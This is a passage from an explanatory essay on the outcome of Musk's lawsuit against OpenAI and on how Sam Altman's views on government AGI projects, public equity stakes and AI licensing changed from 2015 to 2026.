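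Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School took this to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that the court needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). The journalist Garrison Lovely went further in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, arguing that the judge would have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Lovely seems to have mistaken what she doubted, since she accepted Musk's standing as a donor for the purposes of the motion but was unsure whether there was a trust to enforce.

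### What Musk asked for

According to OpenAI (2026), Musk told the court in January 2026 that if he won, he wanted the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. His expert reached the figure by multiplying the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that the expert attributed to Musk's gifts. Such an award would have taken more than three-quarters of what the Foundation's stake was worth when the restructuring closed, even though Musk's stated aim was to rescue the charity.

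On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request to ask that all the defendants' wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, go to the nonprofit. He asked the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, to remove Altman and Brockman as officers, and to undo the October 2025 restructuring. He also asked for an order holding OpenAI to its founding commitments. Under it, the court would have kept authority over future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals, making a federal judge one of the few people who could stop a model.

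OpenAI objected that this was a new case on the eve of trial. The objection had some merit, because in March Musk's lawyer had confirmed to the judge that Musk was seeking the same remedy, the payment to himself, on every claim. OpenAI also said that no court could sensibly supervise a company's business decisions forever, and that such supervision would displace the attorneys general.

### The trial and the verdict

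Gonzalez Rogers had sent the case to trial because the evidence conflicted on whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts and when he had learned enough to sue. Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The trial was about the founders' dealings with one another, and the judge ruled out expert testimony on whether AI might threaten human survival. Closing arguments focused largely on credibility. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told jurors that the defendants could not win unless the jury believed Altman, while OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates" (Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026)).

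On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury's finding was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed, because it depended on the trust claim, according to Local News Matters.

Under the limitation period, Musk had three years to bring the trust claim from the time he discovered the alleged wrong or had reason to discover it. He filed in federal court on 5 August 2024, so the claim was too late if that time came before 5 August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, which moved the cut-off to August 2022. Musk added Microsoft to the case later, and the cut-off for the claim against it was 14 November 2021 (The American Bazaar).

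Musk said he did not understand what had happened until 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. OpenAI pointed to much earlier warnings. Altman had sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk himself wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk did have an answer, because the 2019 message described investors who "should never expect a profit", when the partnership could pay out more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the rest. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk this, or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. But the 2020 post seriously weakens this answer, because someone who believes that Microsoft has captured a charity he funded has good reason to investigate.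 Musk filed the federal case almost four years after that post.

The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued too late. Once they found that he had, they had no reason to consider whether a trust existed or whether anyone had broken it, and the verdict form shows that they didn't (The Decoder (2026)). The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its donors or owed Musk anything.

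The verdict settles even less about the October 2025 restructuring, which closed more than a year after Musk sued. Musk's expert on nonprofits testified that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings, not that one, and Molo told the judge that the attorneys general's role had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". Citing the verdict as approval of the new structure is therefore an overstatement, and so is Musk's posted claim that there is "no question" that Altman and Brockman stole a charity.

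### The appeal

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). It is unclear whether he has filed. A party can normally appeal only after the trial court has finished the whole case, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on part of it. In January 2026, the case still had a second phase ahead, covering antitrust and false-advertising claims against OpenAI and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. If those claims are still open, his appeal may have to wait. Musk's AI company, xAI, filed a brief at the Ninth Circuit in August 2026, but in a separate dispute over trade secrets (MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026)).

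Musk's appeal looks unlikely to succeed, because what he knew, and when, is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to DW. Even if Musk won, the case would probably go to another trial, where a court might finally have to decide whether there was a trust.

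### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

California once let only its attorney general enforce charitable trusts. In 1964 the state's supreme court also let people with a "sufficient special interest" sue, such as a charity's trustees, partly because one public office could not realistically police every charity. In 2005 another California court let a donor sue over the University of California, Los Angeles's failure to properly fill a professorship the donor had endowed.

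In its request to end the case before trial, OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing (OpenAI, 2025). Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, relying on earlier cases and on a newer legal treatise that lists donors among the people who may sue. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit could reject it, but for now it is a helpful precedent for donors.

The right is narrow, though. Musk could try to enforce the terms of his own gifts, but the judge held that he could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. He also could not challenge self-dealing by its directors, because he was no longer a member of the nonprofit and lacked relator status, the attorney general's permission for a private person to bring such a case. Bonta's office refused him that permission in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

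Musk's lawsuit is a good argument for leaving enforcement to public officials. He owned a competitor, had tried to buy the charity's assets, and for months asked for the charity's money. An attorney general has no such interests and can bargain for changes without first proving a breach. Bonta and Jennings got OpenAI to accept rules on safety and the appointment of directors, while Musk got nothing. Private lawsuits can also drain a charity's funds, and donors may disagree about what its purpose requires.

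But public officials can be slow, or decide not to act. OpenAI moved its staff and most of its technology out of the nonprofit in 2019, and neither state sued. Officials also do much of their work in private. Musk's case made information public, much of which the attorneys general may already have known. It revealed that Altman had shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, nearly three years before OpenAI announced the plan to give up nonprofit control. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The case also confirmed the reported 20% annual rise in the profit caps, at least for Microsoft's $10 billion investment, whose cap started at $60 billion. Kolter and Taylor testified under oath about how the nonprofit oversees safety.

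Those disclosures are a strong reason to let donors sue alongside the state, if any money they win goes back to the charity. Musk's April request came close to that. OpenAI replied that a claim for the nonprofit's benefit belongs to the nonprofit, so Musk had no right to bring it. If courts accept that argument, a donor who wants to return money to a charity will be in a weaker position than one who wants to keep it.

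## Altman and OpenAI on a government AGI project and public shares, 2015–2026

Musk's lawsuit also revealed the email in which Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he asked whether Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could attract many of the top 50 researchers by offering them startup-like pay if the project succeeded. Musk replied that night that it was "probably worth a conversation".

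The US government ran the original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Altman seems to have used the name only to convey ambition, since a private firm would start his version and a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. The government would regulate the project, and he promised to "aggressively support all regulation".

In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. Otherwise, he said, people outside the project could fairly ask why its founders "get to decide what happens to me". OpenAI never created the board. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set the quotation beside OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of a safety committee whose members included Altman. The comparison is fair, because an elected board with real powers would have given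 the public more control over OpenAI than anything the company has proposed for itself since.

### Public money and public rules

A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 reported that by 2017 Altman had told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public funding to keep up. When they pressed him for a source, he replied, "I've heard things" (Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*). Intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese project, and one official called the story a "sales pitch", according to Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026).

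According to the same investigation, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which any country that didn't fund OpenAI would put itself in danger. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says that people only "batted around" ideas at a high level (PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*). These reports all rely on one investigation, so they call for some caution. Even if they are right, wanting the government to help pay for AGI, as Altman did, is very different from wanting it to be in charge.

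Altman's 2023 proposals would have given governments much more power. According to Quartz, he asked the Senate in May for safety standards, audits and a new agency to license the development of large AI models. The agency could have stopped a company from building such a model by refusing a license, even if the government owned no part of the company.

On 22 May Altman, Brockman and Sutskever went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. For example, major governments "could set up a project that many current efforts become part of", or developers could agree to limit how fast the most advanced systems improve each year. They also expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which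 inspects nuclear facilities. The new body could audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power and restrict how the developer used its systems. They thought companies should be free to work below that level without licences or audits.

This is the closest OpenAI has come to proposing that a government project absorb it. It resembles the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment, with governments in place of a rival laboratory. But the statement does not specify which governments would be in charge, who would own the results, or what would make a reluctant company join. It says that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but that OpenAI did not yet know how this would work. Altman has elsewhere suggested that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions could write a "governing document" for developers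 to follow (The New Atlantis).

In New Delhi in June 2023, Altman said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea". According to Phartiyal (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*, Altman was talking about research that could improve public services such as health care, not about a state project to build AGI.

### The Pentagon deal and Altman's remark

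Altman made his best-known statement on the subject while defending OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused a similar contract because its terms would not explicitly prohibit mass surveillance of US citizens or weapons that decide to strike without human oversight. On Friday 27 February 2026 the Trump administration said it was labelling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified military networks.

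The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's technology "for all lawful purposes", but also cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would add technical limits, such as software that refuses forbidden requests. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that writing current law into the contract protected against later changes. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that the Pentagon could still change its own weapons policies at any time. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the extra restrictions "window dressing", according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.

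Altman took questions on X that weekend and noted that many were essentially about whether the government should take over AI. He wrote that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this "doesn't seem super likely on current trajectory". He was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives more than elected officials, and said he was "terrified" of AI companies acting "like they have more power than the government".

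The remark commits him to very little, since he said "might", named no government and described no plan. He did not offer to hand over OpenAI or to lobby for a takeover, and he couldn't have offered the company alone, because the Foundation must approve any sale. But he did give up the argument that AGI belongs in private hands as a matter of principle.

His deference to government also has limits. In the same session he said that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution" (Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026)). That is a good limit, but it means OpenAI would follow its own reading of the Constitution even if an elected government read it differently. On surveillance, at least, Altman and Anthropic seem to disagree more about how to write a refusal into a contract than about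 whether a company may refuse the government.

Gizmodo argued that by "government" Altman could only mean Trump, to whom OpenAI executives had given millions of dollars. The argument is hasty, since anyone who prefers elected governments to companies has to accept governments they dislike. But it does show how much Altman's remark left out, because a project that a president directs personally would be very different from one under an agency that answers to Congress and the courts.

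### From a government project to public shares

Altman's practical proposals since 2025 would leave AGI under private control. In November 2025, after another OpenAI executive suggested that the government might help finance AI infrastructure, he wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He wanted the government instead to build its own infrastructure, such as a reserve of computing power, and keep the benefits (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects to hit $20 billion in annual revenue*, 2025). That would give the state some independence from OpenAI but no say over its models.

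Altman was also offering the government shares. Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026) notes that the news site NOTUS reported he first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) puts the first pitch about a year later. If NOTUS is right, Altman was promoting shares well before he said that a government project might be better, so he did not turn to shares after giving up on a government project.

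OpenAI made the idea public in an April 2026 policy paper, which proposed a national Public Wealth Fund. AI companies would donate shares to the fund, which would pass the gains on to citizens. Altman compared the paper's proposals to the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's economic reforms of the 1930s.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving up 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its $852 billion valuation, and wanted other leading AI companies to give similar stakes. OpenAI's stake would come to roughly $125 per person in the United States. The fund would have to sell the shares to pay that out, since they would yield no dividends for some time. OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

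Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a far more aggressive bill on 2 June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The shares would go into a public fund with voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. Sanders's office projects that the fund could reach $7 trillion. Altman discussed public ownership with Sanders in a private meeting that month.

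| | OpenAI's 5% proposal | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns OpenAI | Present shareholders, with 5% going to a public fund | A public fund owns half |
| Who appoints the directors | The Foundation | The Foundation and the fund, if the law overrides the Foundation's sole right |
| Who can stop a model | The PBC or the SSC, as now | Also the fund, if it has enough votes or directors |
| Who gets the profit | The fund gets 5% of what shareholders receive | The fund gets half |

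A 5% stake would give the government almost no control under OpenAI's current structure. Only the Foundation appoints directors, and shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove one, so 5% would rarely affect the outcome. The Next Web notes that the voting rights of the government's shares are still unsettled, and the Foundation could agree to stronger ones. The Trump administration already holds "golden shares" in some companies, which usually let the owner veto certain decisions. One golden share with a veto over model releases would give the government more control than 5% of the ordinary stock.

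Even the 50% stake in Sanders's bill would fall short of the two-thirds needed to remove a director, so the bill's board seats matter more. Granting those seats would require Congress to take away some of the power that the state attorneys general had secured for the charity months earlier.

### Objections to government stakes

A government that owns part of an AI company may regulate it less strictly, because blocking a model could lower the value of the government's shares. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* describes the problem as the state being both "shareholder and referee". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion.

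A stake in OpenAI may tempt the government more for political reasons than for the money. OpenAI's 5% would cover only about two days of federal spending, which is about $7 trillion a year. But Trump has boasted about the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, saying he "should be a stockbroker", and a president who takes credit for a rising share price will find it awkward to block the company's main product. An independent fund would help with this, though if every household had a share in AI companies, voters might dislike strict rules too. The 5% proposal looks especially weak here because it would give the government a reason to go easy on OpenAI without giving it any power over the board.

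Sanders argues that public shares would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. But David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", and that a state in control of AI could use it to watch citizens, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour.

Sacks's warning is a strong argument against a government AGI project. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company, and a state laboratory would have found it much harder to refuse. Altman said he would be terrified of a government that approved mass surveillance, but he did not explain how a government project would guard against one. The warning applies less to Sanders's fund, which would share power with private owners, and hardly at all to a 5% stake without special rights. The administration's treatment of Anthropic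 showed that a government can put heavy pressure on an AI company without owning any of it.

Others think the proposals mainly serve OpenAI. Investors told Axios the offer looked like a "PR stunt", and one who has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win the administration's favour (Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). Fortune (2026) reported that critics of the April paper described its ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism". One critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's AI safety law, SB 53, before it passed.

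OpenAI surely stands to gain, but $42.6 billion is a large gift even if it is self-interested. It makes more sense to compare the gift with the obvious alternative, a tax, which the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston summed up as "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax applies to every company whether it agrees or not, and Congress, rather than OpenAI, would set the amount. Shares have one advantage, because a tax on profits raises nothing from a company that is losing billions, while the value of its shares already reflects the profits investors expect. Lichtenberg calls a public stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". That seems wrong for donated shares, which would cost taxpayers nothing, although the government might later feel pressure to rescue a company that millions of households partly owned.

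In early July a person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were "very preliminary". A deal would probably need an act of Congress, and neither OpenAI nor the White House had confirmed any terms. No agreement has become public since.

### From licences to voluntary review

Altman's position on regulation has changed more than his position on ownership. In 2023 he asked for an agency that could refuse a licence. In the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web, he spent weeks in Washington urging Congress to fund AI testing "rather than require model approvals". Under that approach, the government might learn that a model is dangerous, but the company would still decide whether to release it.

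OpenAI never wanted licences for weaker systems, but that doesn't explain the change, because its models are now far more capable than they were in 2023. GPT-6 Astra was the first it rated "critical" for cyber capability, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A more likely explanation is that licensing had little effect on OpenAI while it was only an idea, but by 2026 it could have delayed the company's most important products. Altman may also have become more wary of giving officials that power after seeing how they treated Anthropic.

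The voluntary system has still given officials some influence over releases. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. In July Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before releasing its newest models, but did not say what had changed (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). In September he confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra. He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it." The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, so the public can't judge how well officials use their influence. A company could also refuse the next review.

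OpenAI has supported some binding rules. In August it backed the California law that Calvin had accused it of undermining. The law requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report any loss of control of a model, and OpenAI asked the state to add monitoring of models during development. That month Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a few companies or people would end up controlling AI, and that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026)). In September he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and he backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down.

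At the end of September, Brockman and other technology executives signed an agreement at the White House on voluntary safety standards. Altman later called it "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed (Stan 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). Amodei has proposed something much stronger, a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse a model's release.

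Politico asked Altman about this gap in an interview in early October. Altman said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and for "people having the agency", but should not accept catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He also rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, calling that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic answered that the rules it wants would apply only to the most advanced models (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

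The view Altman rejected is close to OpenAI's 2019 plan, in which one company might build AGI and pass most of the wealth to humanity through a nonprofit. Rejecting it is also hard to reconcile with his remark after the Pentagon deal, since a government AGI project could put the technology in a single place too. The two would be consistent if the government let everyone use what it built. When Altman talks about agency, he mostly seems to mean that people should be able to use powerful AI, but hundreds of millions of people can use ChatGPT without having any say in what OpenAI builds next.

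OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. Altman's preference for testing over approval suggests that the company would resist them. He would find it hard to oppose them on principle, because he wrote in the Financial Times in the summer that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".
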